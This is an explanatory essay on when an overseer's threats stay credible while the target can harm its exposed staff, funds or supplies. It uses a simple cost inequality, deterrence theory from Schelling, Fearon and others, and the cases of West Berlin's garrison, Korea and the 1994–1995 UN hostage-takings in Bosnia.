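# Can an Overseer Threaten a Target That Holds Its People, Money or Tools?

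## What makes a threat credible, and what exposed assets change

A threat is a conditional promise to do harm. Courts, regulators, sanctions committees and military alliances routinely use threats to influence the parties they oversee. A threat works only if the target expects the overseer to carry it out. That expectation weakens when the overseer depends on things the target can harm or withhold, such as staff living in the target's country, funds that come from it, or equipment that nobody else supplies. Peacekeepers, weapons inspectors and international courts have all faced this problem. Governments now also face it with AI companies whose products they use and whose conduct they want to control.

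Suppose an international agency keeps sixty inspectors in the capital of a country that has agreed to close a weapons plant. The agency warns that it will freeze the government's foreign accounts if the plant reopens. The inspectors live in two hotels, and the local police could detain all of them in an afternoon. Whether the government keeps the plant closed depends partly on how badly it needs the money, and partly on whether it thinks the agency would freeze the accounts while the police could detain its inspectors.

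The agency here is the *overseer*, a body or state that supervises another party's conduct and can threaten to punish it. The government is the *target*, the party whose conduct the overseer wants to prevent or change. The inspectors are an *exposed asset*, meaning any people, money, equipment, services or access that the overseer values and the target can harm or withhold. A threat is *credible* if the target believes the overseer would carry it out because, when the time came, the overseer would rather act than back down. It is *effective* if it changes the target's conduct. A credible threat can be ineffective, because the government may fully expect to lose its accounts and reopen the plant anyway.

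Exposure can weaken a threat through the *hostage effect*, in which the overseer would lose the exposed asset by carrying out the threat. It can also strengthen a threat through the *tripwire effect*, in which harm to the exposed people would make backing down too damaging for the overseer. The tripwire effect was part of the reasoning behind the small American garrison in West Berlin. The *cost of backing down* is what the overseer loses in reputation, office or legal standing if it threatens and then does nothing. An overseer is *tying its hands* when it raises this cost in advance so that the target will believe the threat. A *counter-threat* is the target's own threat to harm the exposed asset if the overseer punishes it. The government in the example could make one without words by parking a few police vans outside the hotels.

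### Preventing an act and forcing a change

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he separates threats meant to keep an adversary from starting something, which is deterrence, from threats meant to make an adversary do something, which he called "compellence". A deterrer prepares its threat and waits, indefinitely if necessary, for the adversary to take the step that brings on the clash, whereas a compeller has to take that step itself. A compeller needs a deadline, because without one the adversary can keep putting off compliance. It also often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the adversary gives way, so the punishment must be one that the compeller can bear for as long as the pressure takes to work.

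The agency only has to wait while the plant is closed, but once the plant has reopened, the agency has to freeze the accounts and keep them frozen, perhaps for months. The police can still enter the hotels throughout the freeze. Exposure should therefore weaken a compellent threat more than a deterrent one. Much oversight is at least partly compellent, because the overseer usually learns of misconduct after it has begun, and Schelling notes that a demand to stop something already under way is somewhat compellent.

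He also insists that a threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" does not restrain someone who expects to be shot anyway. Exposure can help the overseer provide that assurance. An agency with sixty people in the capital has a good reason not to freeze the accounts of a government that has complied, and the government can see that. Reiter (2025) notes in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that belligerents in the Peloponnesian Wars exchanged hostages so that each side could trust the other to keep a peace agreement. An overseer who pulls its people out before a deadline therefore makes its threat stronger but its assurance weaker. The target may take the evacuation as a sign that it will be punished whatever it does, which would leave it little reason to comply.

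### What the overseer would want when the time came

Schelling observes that states have bluffed, and that they have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act. An adversary knows this, so it judges a threat by the choice the threatener will face later. If the threatener will still be able to back down comfortably, the adversary will expect it to. Schelling therefore advises a threatener to put itself beforehand in a position where it cannot fail to react, or where not reacting would do it overwhelming harm.

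Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, writes the later choice down as a condition. One state, the defender, holds a good that another state, the challenger, demands. The defender can threaten, the challenger can then resist or give up, and if the challenger resists, the defender must fight or yield. Fighting wins the good with probability *p*, so it is worth *pv* − *c*, where *v* is the value of the good and *c* the cost of war. Yielding loses the good and brings an extra reputational loss, *a*, for having threatened and backed down. The defender will fight only if

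*pv* − *c* > −*a*

which Slantchev calls the defender's credibility constraint. Nothing in it requires war to be attractive. Slantchev in fact assumes that war is worse for either side than going without the good, so that *pv* − *c* is below zero, and the threat can be credible all the same. Having made it, the defender can no longer give up the good free of charge.

An exposed overseer has one more thing to lose. The inequality that follows is a simplification made for this reference; it rearranges Slantchev's condition and adds a term for the exposed assets. The overseer acts if

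*V* + *R* > *C* + *qH*

where *V* is the benefit of punishing, *R* the cost of backing down, *C* the direct cost of acting, *H* the value of the exposed assets, and *q* the chance that the target harms them in return. (*V*, *R* and *C* play the parts of *pv*, *a* and *c*.)

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the agency gains 10 from freezing the accounts, loses 4 by running the freeze, loses 3 if it backs down, and loses 20 (*H*) if the sixty inspectors are detained. It acts only if 13 is greater than 4 + 20*q*, so *q* must be below 0.45. If the government can make detention look more likely than that, it can ignore the threat. If the agency first brings forty-five inspectors home, *H* falls to 5 and the right-hand side can't exceed 9. The threat is then credible at every *q*, even if the remaining fifteen are certain to be detained. Any *H* below 9 gives the same result, so the agency could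 have brought fewer inspectors home.

| Change from the starting case | The threat is credible if |
| --- | --- |
| None (*V* = 10, *R* = 3, *C* = 4, *H* = 20) | *q* is below 0.45 |
| Cheaper punishment (*C* = 2) | *q* is below 0.55 |
| Higher cost of backing down (*R* = 8) | *q* is below 0.70 |
| Half the assets withdrawn (*H* = 10) | *q* is below 0.90 |
| Three quarters withdrawn (*H* = 5) | *q* takes any value |

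*H* will rarely fall in proportion to the number of people exposed, because fifteen detained inspectors may trouble a government at home nearly as much as sixty. The chance *q* must be the *added* chance of harm from punishment. If the police would detain the inspectors whether or not the agency froze the accounts, holding back does not make them safer, and *q* is zero however hostile the government is. *R* also depends on what happens to the exposed people. If the police detain them first, public anger might push *R* far above 3 and make it harder for the agency to do nothing, which is the tripwire effect in the model's terms.

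A threat can satisfy the inequality and still fail. Slantchev gives the challenger, here the target, a constraint of the same form as the defender's. It will resist even a credible threat if it prefers fighting to conceding. A successful threat therefore has to convince the target that punishment is likely enough, and that the punishment would be bad enough compared with what the overseer demands. Bringing inspectors home makes punishment more believable but no more severe. A government that values its weapons plant more than its foreign accounts will keep the plant running despite a threat to those accounts, even if every inspector is safe at home.

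### The counter-threat has to be believed as well

The value of *q* depends on a decision by the target. Detaining the inspectors after the accounts are frozen does not unfreeze the accounts. It may bring heavier sanctions or a rescue by force, and the government loses any benefit it could get from the inspectors' presence, such as a clean report later. A supplier that cuts off an overseer loses a customer. The target will therefore retaliate only if it, too, would then prefer acting to backing down, and an overseer who can see that retaliation would hurt the target badly should set *q* low.

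A hostage also gives leverage only while unharmed. Schelling illustrates this with a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The mate laughs because the captive knows that a dead man cannot tell them, and the captain puts the knife away. In the model, assets that the target has already destroyed drop out of *H*, so the overseer is freer to punish than before.

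This weakness does not affect all counter-threats equally. The government has sixty captives, where the pirate has one, so it can mistreat a few and keep its hold on the rest. It can also proceed by small steps, cancelling a visa one week and confiscating a radio the next. Schelling calls this salami tactics, because each step is too small to provoke the response that all of them together would have provoked. If the exposed asset is a service or a flow of money, the target can withhold it and later restore it, so carrying out the counter-threat does not use it up. A supplier that switches off a system, for example, can offer to switch it back on the same day. Other things equal, this makes a threat to withhold easier to believe than a threat to destroy. But a long interruption gives the overseer time and reason to find a replacement, and the target then loses its leverage.

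A target may even gain by seeming indifferent to its own losses. Schelling retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who makes explosives for anarchists carries a charge in his jacket and keeps one hand on the trigger. The London police leave him alone because they believe he would set it off, even though it would kill him too. Schelling doubts that a government that has to appear responsible can seem this indifferent for long, and the same doubt applies to most companies. An armed faction with little to lose might manage it better. In the example, a government that persuaded the agency to put *q* at 0.6 would have blocked the freeze, even if it had no intention of touching anyone, since the right-hand side would come to 16 against 13.

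### Changing the terms

The overseer can try to change each part of the inequality, and the methods differ considerably in how much the overseer loses if the threat fails.

Reducing *H* means withdrawing people, moving funds, or finding a second source for whatever the target supplies. This often ends the oversight, since inspectors who have gone home cannot inspect, and staff are also exposed on the way to the airport. Reducing *q* can mean posting guards, threatening a separate penalty for harming staff (which the target must also believe), or choosing a punishment that gives the target less occasion to retaliate. Schelling gives an example of the last option from June 1945. French forces under de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman notified de Gaulle that the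 French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the French, who depended completely on those supplies, gave way. The French had threatened to respond to expulsion by force, and withholding supplies did not trigger that threat. Truman was also lucky that France depended on the United States rather than the reverse.

Slow, mild pressure of this sort may also lower *C*. Schelling compares the landlord who turns off the water and electricity with one who throws the tenant out by hand. But a milder punishment may be worth less to the overseer, and that loss on the left-hand side would offset some of the gain on the right. An overseer cannot easily raise *V* by making itself care more about a violation, but it can keep its threats for the violations it does care about.

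The literature on commitment deals mostly with the remaining term, *R*, which is what an overseer loses by backing down. An overseer can raise *R* by announcing its threat in public, staking an official's career on it, or writing the punishment into law so that a finding of violation triggers it. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. He also describes how one commitment can support another. On this reasoning, the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviet Union would not believe that it would react elsewhere. Similarly, an overseer with many targets has a larger *R* because the others are watching. But a government that pledged its honour over every small matter would "cheapen the currency", in Schelling's phrase,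 and make its pledges less credible.

Raising *R* and lowering *H* can both make a threat believable, but they leave the overseer in very different positions if the target defies it. Suppose again that detention is certain. An agency that ties its hands until *R* reaches 15 will freeze the accounts, because acting leaves it at −14 (10 − 4 − 20) and backing down would leave it at −15. The threat is credible, but if the government defies it, the agency freezes the accounts and sixty of its inspectors are detained. If it had not tied its hands, it could have backed down with a loss of 3. The agency that brought three quarters of its people home gets +1 from acting (10 − 4 − 5).

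### Tying hands and sinking costs

All this assumes that the target knows the numbers, but it usually has to guess them, and an overseer who would never act has reason to claim that it would. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2004), a draft of an article published the following year, argues that if words alone could convince an opponent, resolved and unresolved leaders would both use them, so the opponent would have no reason to believe them. A signal is convincing only if an unresolved leader would be unwilling to send it.

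*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of sending a costly signal, and this distinction has organised the research since. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer later only if they fail to follow through. For Fearon, this penalty is chiefly the anger of voters and other domestic audiences. Leaders sink costs when they spend something at the outset that they cannot recover, for instance by mobilising troops. In the model, tying hands raises *R*. A purely sunk cost does not appear in the inequality, because the overseer bears it whether or not it acts. It affects only what the target infers, for example that an agency that spends heavily over a weapons plant probably has a large *V*.

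Fearon draws two main results from a formal model of each case. First, in equilibrium leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. If they send one and the other side challenges them, they respond. Second, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands brings a greater risk of war. In the example, the agency loses nothing by making a public pledge if the government keeps the plant closed, whereas it cannot recover money it spent to impress the government. But if the government reopens the plant, the pledge pushes the agency into a confrontation it might otherwise have avoided. Fearon treats the absence of bluffing in the models as a puzzle, since real leaders sometimes bluff.

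*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) argues that mobilisation, the main example of a sunk cost, also ties hands. It costs money regardless of the outcome, but it also raises the chance of winning if war comes, which makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. In a model where mobilisation has both effects, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium, and keeping the peace may require larger forces than a war would. Slantchev's 2004 draft also describes how mobilisation can end in war. The defender, unsure how much the challenger values the disputed territory, may commit enough force to make itself willing to fight but too little to make the challenger give up. If the challenger has likewise mobilised enough to be willing to fight but too little to make the defender give up, they go to war even though no uncertainty remains between them.

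An exposed overseer's preparations often both signal its resolve and change its situation. Suppose an overseer pays for a substitute for a service that the target could cut off. The money is spent whether or not the overseer acts, so spending it is some evidence of resolve. The substitute also lowers *H*, so the overseer has less to fear from acting. The target has to take that into account even if it suspects that the overseer is bluffing.

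*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are costs that the sender has already paid but can offset later by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low, while the other three did so only when they were high. The cost of the substitute service may be partly reducible, since an overseer who has paid for it gets full use of it only by dropping the target. Applying results from controlled experiments directly to governments would be a stretch, but they give some reason to think that low-cost gestures of resolve achieve little.

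Scholars disagree about how often states tie their hands. Reiter argues that the accepted picture of the Cold War, with its binding alliances, tripwire forces and leaders feigning madness, is mistaken, and that states prefer flexible commitments that let them stay out of the wrong war. If he is right, a target should suspect that an overseer's real *R* is smaller than its public statements suggest. The suspicion should be strongest where carrying out the threat would endanger the overseer's own people, because an agency in that position has more reason than most to want a way out.

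### Why the visible failures mislead

Political scientists have tried to measure how often military deterrence works by counting cases, and their counts differ widely. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which a state tried to protect another from attack, and judged that the deterrent threat had succeeded in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only ten as genuine examples of this kind of crisis, and found at most two successes. The two pairs agreed on what deterrence meant, and their disagreement seemed to be about how to read the historical record.

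Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, offers another explanation. Political scientists distinguish general deterrence, which can work before anyone issues a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which a state can attempt after one. Only immediate deterrence produces a crisis for historians to count. A challenger decides whether to start a crisis partly by judging how likely the defender is to fight. If the defender looks likely to fight, only challengers who want the prize badly enough to accept the risk start one. The defender's threat is then believable, but these challengers had already allowed for it. If the defender looked weak beforehand, opportunists also start crises, and even a doubtful threat may make them back down.

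So across a set of crises, more credible threats should fail more often, although in any single crisis more credibility would help. Lebow and Stein had excluded many cases because the threats did not seem serious, and Fearon argues that this left them with the determined challengers. He compares two crises. In 1914 Austria's leaders expected Serbia to resist their ultimatum. Serbia mobilised, which gave them strong reason to believe it would fight, but this did not stop them. In 1903 Germany pressed Venezuela over unpaid debts, expecting the United States to stay out. Theodore Roosevelt concentrated warships in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. These were not very strong evidence that he would go to war with Germany, but Germany agreed to arbitration.

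The same filter tends to keep two kinds of cases involving exposed overseers out of the public record: threats that work and threats that are never made. If the agency's threat keeps the plant closed, no journalist writes about it, and nobody can say with confidence that the threat was the reason. The threats that become public therefore come disproportionately from cases where the target wanted its prize very much, or where it saw the agency's inspectors in its hotels and decided that the agency would not dare to act. Other threats are never made. In the version of Slantchev's game where both sides know everything, a defender facing a challenger who would rather fight than concede does not threaten at all, because the threat could only lead to a war that is worse than the loss. An agency that expects the police to detain its inspectors may likewise never mention the foreign accounts, and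 its silence will look like satisfaction with the plant.

Well-known hostage crises and supply disputes therefore cannot show how often exposed overseers succeed. The sample is biased in both directions, since it leaves out threats that worked and overseers that exposure kept from making threats. Individual cases are better evidence on narrower questions, such as what officials on each side feared, whether the overseer moved its people before it acted, and whether the target carried out its counter-threat once the punishment had begun.

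## Garrisons meant to make a threat believable: West Berlin and other tripwire forces

The Western garrison in West Berlin seems to contradict the hostage effect. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, and the victors of the Second World War divided the city into four sectors, according to the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Standoff in Berlin*. American, British and French troops occupied the western three. Schelling put the American force at 7,000 and the whole Allied force at 12,000. Realtime1960s' *U.S Commander in Berlin not Worried about Defending Allied Sector*, a digest of news from August 1961, counts 5,000 American soldiers, surrounded by 20 or more Soviet divisions in East Germany.

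Nobody expected this force to hold the city. The US European Command's article *August* describes the choices General Norstad, the Allied commander in Europe, would have faced if the Soviet Union had isolated West Berlin: evacuate the city, endure a siege, or force a way in from West Germany. He had too few troops in Europe to force a way in, and trying would probably have led to nuclear war.

The Soviet army could therefore have killed or captured the garrison whenever it chose. Schelling thought this vulnerability committed the United States to respond, rather than making it more cautious. He asked what so few soldiers could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths, he argued, would put so much American honour and reputation at stake that the United States could not let the matter end there. He also thought West Berlin was too small for the Western powers to overlook even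 a minor encroachment.

### Why the same exposure can work in opposite directions

The inspectors in the earlier example come to harm if the agency freezes the government's accounts, so the agency can protect them by doing nothing. A garrison comes to harm when the target attacks, before the overseer has to choose whether to respond. Holding back cannot save soldiers who are already dead, so their deaths can raise *R* without adding to *qH*, the expected loss from retaliation.

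Suppose that responding to an attack on a distant city is worth 2 to the overseer (*V*), and that it would lose 1 by backing down (*R*) and 6 by going to war (*C*). *V* + *R* is 3, which is less than *C*, so the threat is not credible. The overseer then stations soldiers in the city, where an attacker would have to kill them. If their deaths would raise *R* to 5, *V* + *R* becomes 7 and the threat is credible, even though *V* and *C* stay the same. The deaths have to raise *R* above 4, however, or the overseer will still prefer to back down.

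Soldiers whom the attacker captures alive may raise *R*, as dead soldiers do, but they also become hostages. If the overseer values the captives at 4 and thinks there is a 50% chance that the target would kill them in reply to a counter-attack, the right-hand side rises from 6 to 8 and the threat fails again.

A blockade could also have made the Berlin garrison hostages without a shot being fired, because the Western powers would have had to start the fighting to relieve it. The option Norstad considered viable was to send armed probes towards the city, with a corps-sized force ready to rescue a probe if the Soviets or East Germans stood their ground. The other side would then have had to decide whether to start shooting. The garrison did not prevent milder pressure either. According to a history of the 1961 crisis on the CIA's website, Soviet and East German soldiers harassed American vehicles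 and troop trains heading into the city, and the Soviets repeatedly tried to inspect Allied vehicles without authority.

### Did the Berlin garrison deter an attack?

The garrison can have deterred an attack only if the Soviet Union might otherwise have made one. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, cite research in archives that opened after Schelling wrote, which indicates that Stalin did not intend to invade West Berlin in 1948 and that Khrushchev did not intend to in the 1950s or early 1960s. East German and Soviet officials discussed how to sustain the East German economy, stem the flow of migrants to the West, win recognition for East Germany, and perhaps close access to the city. They did not discuss an invasion, even as a contingency. Khrushchev publicly called the idea that the West would fight for West Berlin "a fairy tale", but he had said privately in June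 1959 that it was not worth pushing the West to the wall. Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison deterred no attack because none was planned.

That goes further than the evidence allows. Fearon's distinction between general and immediate deterrence matters here, because if a garrison made an invasion plainly too dangerous, officials might never have discussed one. The archives are evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders had an invasion ready and the garrison held them back. They don't rule out that the garrison helped stop Soviet leaders from considering an invasion, but they can't confirm it either, because the garrison was only part of what the Soviet Union faced. During the 1961 crisis, the US defence secretary announced that half of the country's strategic bomber wings would go on 15-minute alert. By that October, according to the U.S. Army's *Tensions ran high at Checkpoint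 Charlie in 1961*, the United States had also added almost 120,000 reserve troops to the active army and more than 80,000 to its regular strength.

### Attackers who hoped to finish first

Reiter and Poast define a tripwire force as one too small to stop or significantly slow an attack. They argue that such a force can fail even when its deaths would give the defender a strong motive to fight. The attacker may hope for a *fait accompli*, in which it overruns the territory before reinforcements arrive, digs in, and leaves the defender to decide whether recapturing it is worth a longer and harder war. In the numerical example, if a quick conquest raises the defender's losses from going to war from 6 to 8, the threat stops being credible even though the deaths have raised *R* to 5.

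Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, and American leaders described the reduced force as a "trip-wire". Stalin approved an invasion in April 1950 after Kim assured him that it would be over within days. "The war should be quick and speedy," Stalin told him, so that the Americans would have no time to come to their senses. The North invaded in June. The United States went to war within days, before the North could win as Stalin had hoped, but deterrence had already failed.

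The comparison is suggestive, but that year the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won in China. Many writers have also blamed a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, appeared to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast answer that Stalin still worried about American intervention after the speech, and that Soviet and Chinese officials privately called it a "smokescreen". They do not claim that the troop reduction was enough by itself to cause the invasion. It is also hard to tell whether the larger force of 1949 deterred Stalin because it could fight well or because killing 20,000 Americans would have made a wider war almost certain.

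Belgium in 1914 gives clearer evidence on that last point, although the argument is counterfactual because Britain had no troops there before the war. Germany's plan depended on crossing Belgium fast enough to defeat France before Russia was ready. Its military leaders expected Britain to intervene eventually and intended to invade anyway. Reiter and Poast infer that a token British force would have changed nothing, because it would only have confirmed what the generals already expected. A larger force might have delayed the Germans at the fortress city of Liège, where the Belgian chief of staff wanted 60,000 defenders but had 25,000 when they arrived. In this report's terms, the threat of British intervention was credible to the German generals but not effective.

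The same concern applies to NATO's forces in the Baltic states. In 2016 the alliance agreed to station multinational battle groups of about 1,200 troops each in Poland and the three Baltic countries. A RAND war game that year found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

### Whether soldiers' deaths make a public want war

Schelling's argument also assumes that the deaths would make doing nothing very damaging for leaders. American history has several counterexamples. By October 1941 German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, yet there was no public outcry and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually brought its forces home.

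Survey experiments have produced mixed results. Reiter and Poast describe one by Michael Tomz in which a US president threatens to expel an invader from a neighbouring country and then does nothing. Participants disapproved of the president more when they read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain, with a prime minister who failed to act on a threat against a terrorist group holding British soldiers. Participants disapproved more when they learned that four British combat pilots had died.

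Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward instead studied support for going to war. In their online experiment, described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), 1,200 participants each read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios, including whether American troops were in the victim's territory.

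| Feature of the scenario | Approximate change in support for intervention |
| --- | --- |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present, compared with none | +3 points |
| A few thousand US troops present, compared with none | +3 points |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | +5 points |
| Intervention would probably fail, compared with almost certain success | −15 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −17 points |

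The troops in these scenarios had not been attacked, so the experiment could not show the effect of their deaths. A later working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), reports two experiments using scenarios in which an enemy attacked American troops overseas. The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a wish for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. Musgrave and Ward's journal article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

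The two groups of experiments are compatible. Tomz and the British researchers measured anger at a leader who had backed down, which is close to *R*. Support for intervention depends on every term in the inequality, and Musgrave and Ward's participants reacted much more to the expected casualties and the chance of success. So deaths probably raise *R*, but the prospect of a large war can outweigh the increase. A leader may also be able to hold *R* down if the public mainly wants revenge. Rachel Stein, quoted by Reiter and Poast, finds that a vengeful public does not drag a reluctant leader into war, and that leaders have to arouse its desire for revenge with their own rhetoric.

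Reiter goes further in his 2025 book and disputes that governments send small garrisons abroad to tie their own hands. He finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not deploy troops to Europe for that purpose. During the Berlin crises of 1958–1959 and 1961, American officials saw that soldiers' deaths might drag the country into an unwanted war, and they took steps to make such deaths less likely. This is good evidence that they did not want a tripwire, but they would have had little reason to take those steps unless they believed that the deaths could force them into war. Reiter allows for this, since part of his argument is that states avoid some ways of tying their hands precisely because they would work.

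### The case for tripwires

Gartzke and Kagotani's *Being There* (2017) found, in data since the Second World War, that deterrence failed more often for American allies when a larger share of US military power was near their territory but not on it. A larger share on the ally's own territory strengthened deterrence. This supports putting people where an attack would hit them, but it does not isolate the tripwire effect, because troops on the spot can also fight. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force makes it hard for the defender to back down, through a nationalist reaction that the dissertation expects in any country.

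A better reply to the survey evidence is that a tripwire can deter an attack without making war certain, or even likely. The target cannot know exactly how the overseer would react to the deaths, so it must estimate the chance of a response. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by taking a city unopposed and lose 190 if a general war followed. The attack is worth making only if the chance of war is below 5 per cent. A garrison that raises this chance from 3 to 8 per cent deters the attack, even though the defender would probably still do nothing.

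The reply works well for West Berlin, where a response might have led to nuclear war, but much less well when the punishment is mild. If the attacker stood to lose only 10, the chance of a response would have to reach 50 per cent to deter an attack, so the same rise from 3 to 8 per cent would make no difference.

### When an overseer's staff would act as a tripwire

Exposed civilian staff could strengthen a threat in the same way, but only if the target could not commit the forbidden act without harming them. The sixty inspectors in their hotels do not meet this condition, because the government can reopen the weapons plant and leave them alone until the agency freezes its accounts. If the inspectors lived inside the plant, the government would have to remove them before restarting production. But it would have good reason to remove them unharmed, since that would cause much less anger than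 killing them.

The target must also end up with no captives. If the police took some of the inspectors from the plant to a prison, the government would have hostages whose treatment depended on what the agency did next.

Somebody with power over the agency's decision would then have to prefer a response to a withdrawal. An international agency has no voters, and the governments whose citizens had died might call their other citizens home. Reiter and Poast point out that no reinforcements came to rescue the peacekeepers massacred in Rwanda, although some advocates of peacekeeping have argued that peacekeepers' deaths would ensure a larger intervention.

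Even an angry overseer needs a punishment that it can still carry out after losing its people and that outweighs what the target gains from the forbidden act. Nuclear bombers backed the Berlin garrison, whereas the agency can only freeze some bank accounts.

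## UN peacekeepers taken hostage in Bosnia, 1994–1995

UN peacekeepers in Bosnia were about as exposed as the garrison in West Berlin. They were lightly armed, and many of them worked in territory that the Bosnian Serb army held or could shell. For most of 1994 and 1995, Bosnian Serb forces detained peacekeepers when NATO bombed, and the bombing stopped. The peacekeepers' exposure therefore restrained outside powers, although attacks on them might have acted as a tripwire and drawn those powers into the war. On 30 August 1995, NATO began a much larger campaign with the UN's consent. Apart from a pause of a few days, it continued until 14 September, when the Bosnian Serbs agreed to withdraw their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo.

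### Two organisations behind one threat

The war began in April 1992, and the Bosnian Serbs made most of their territorial gains in the first two months. The United Nations Protection Force (UNPROFOR) was there to help deliver humanitarian aid. In 1993 the Security Council also told it to deter attacks on six "safe areas": Sarajevo, Srebrenica, Žepa, Goražde, Tuzla and Bihać. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then Secretary-General, thought this would take about 34,000 troops. The Council authorised 7,600, and the last of them arrived a year later. *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a United Nations history of the safe areas by his successor, Kofi Annan, gives these figures.

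NATO's aircraft were supposed to make up for the missing soldiers. They could provide *close air support* to protect peacekeepers under immediate attack, or carry out *air strikes*, which could hit targets far from the fighting for a wider military or political purpose. Under the "dual key" arrangement of August 1993, both UNPROFOR's Force Commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe had to approve an air strike. In practice, a request from a unit in the field had to go through UN headquarters in Sarajevo and Zagreb, and Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's Special Representative, usually made the final UN decision.

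NATO and the UN both had to approve air strikes. NATO risked some aircraft and its reputation, while the UN risked soldiers, unarmed observers, and aid convoys that could cross Serb-held land only with the Serbs' permission. General Michael Rose, the British officer who commanded UNPROFOR in Bosnia in 1994, later pointed out that 2.7 million people depended on UN aid. He said that movement across Serb-held territory stopped "and people died" every time he called for air strikes.

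In the inequality set out earlier, *H*, the value of the exposed assets, was therefore far larger for the UN than for NATO. Both organisations had to approve an air strike, so the threat was only as credible as the UN's willingness to approve one. To prevent a strike, the Bosnian Serbs needed to deter only the UN.

### The Sarajevo ultimatum of February 1994

On 5 February 1994 a mortar round killed 68 people in Sarajevo's Markale market. Four days later NATO gave the Bosnian Serbs ten days to move their heavy weapons at least 20 km from the city centre or put them under UN control. It told the Bosnian government to hand over its own heavy weapons to the UN. After the deadline, either side's heavy weapons would be subject to air strikes if they were still within 20 km of the centre and not under UN control.

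Rose opposed the plan because he feared it would drag the UN into the war, and he negotiated a ceasefire on similar terms the same day. He thought the Serbs accepted it at once partly because of NATO's threat. By the deadline the two sides had moved or handed over many, but not all, of their weapons. Shelling fell sharply, and for several months life in the city was closer to normal. Boutros-Ghali attributed the success to "enforcement by a credible third party". Rose's negotiations probably also helped, and the arrival of a Russian battalion in a Serb-held district of the city may have too.

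Several hundred UN soldiers, mainly French and Ukrainian, moved into Serb-held areas around Sarajevo to guard the places where the Serbs had left their weapons. UNPROFOR had never had a significant presence there before. Some observers objected that these soldiers could be taken hostage in a crisis. The UN had few people on the Serb side of the line when NATO made its threat, but the settlement left the UN much more exposed the next time a threat was needed.

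### Goražde and Bihać

The Serbs attacked Goražde on 31 March 1994, when the UN had only eight unarmed observers in the town. On 10 April American F-16s dropped three bombs on a Serb artillery command post. The shelling stopped, and General Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, warned that UN personnel would die if NATO attacked again. The shelling resumed the next day, and a second air attack halted it. On 14 April Serb forces took about 150 UN personnel hostage, most of them soldiers guarding weapons near Sarajevo. Two days later a Serb missile shot down a NATO aircraft. That evening the Serbs agreed to a ceasefire and to free the hostages in return for an end to NATO's air patrols over Goražde.

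Serb troops kept advancing on Goražde. On 22 April NATO threatened to bomb military targets within 20 km of the town centre unless they stopped attacking and pulled back 3 km. They advanced no further after 24 April, but kept about 15 per cent of what the UN had taken to be the safe area. UNPROFOR's officers concluded that the Serbs had moved in steps, pausing after each one to see whether NATO would bomb. This resembles Schelling's account of salami tactics. The case does not clearly show that holding hostages weakens a threat, because the ultimatum seems to have had some influence barely a week after the hostage-taking. By then, however, the Serbs had agreed to release their captives and held most of the ground around the town.

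The UN fared worse at Bihać. In October 1994 Bosnian government troops broke out of the safe area, and Serb forces counter-attacked. On 21 November NATO bombed Udbina airfield, in Serb-held Croatia, which Serb aircraft had been using for attacks on Bihać. UNPROFOR insisted that NATO hit only the airstrip, not the aircraft. Serb troops entered the safe area on 23 November. They detained peacekeepers again that month. Most accounts put the number at several hundred, although the United Nations' 1999 report gives no count in its narrative of Bihać.

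NATO was reluctant to bomb more widely unless it could first destroy the Serbs' anti-aircraft missiles. UNPROFOR refused to allow this because it might provoke the Serbs into attacking peacekeepers. The peacekeepers' exposure therefore raised *C*, the direct cost of acting, as well as *H*, because NATO's pilots would have had to fly within range of missiles they could not bomb. When countries with troops in Bosnia met on 28 November, nine speakers backed UNPROFOR's caution and eight could not understand why it wasn't doing more. Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council on 1 December that the troops' "extreme and unavoidable vulnerability" to hostage-taking was one reason air power could do little to deter a determined opponent.

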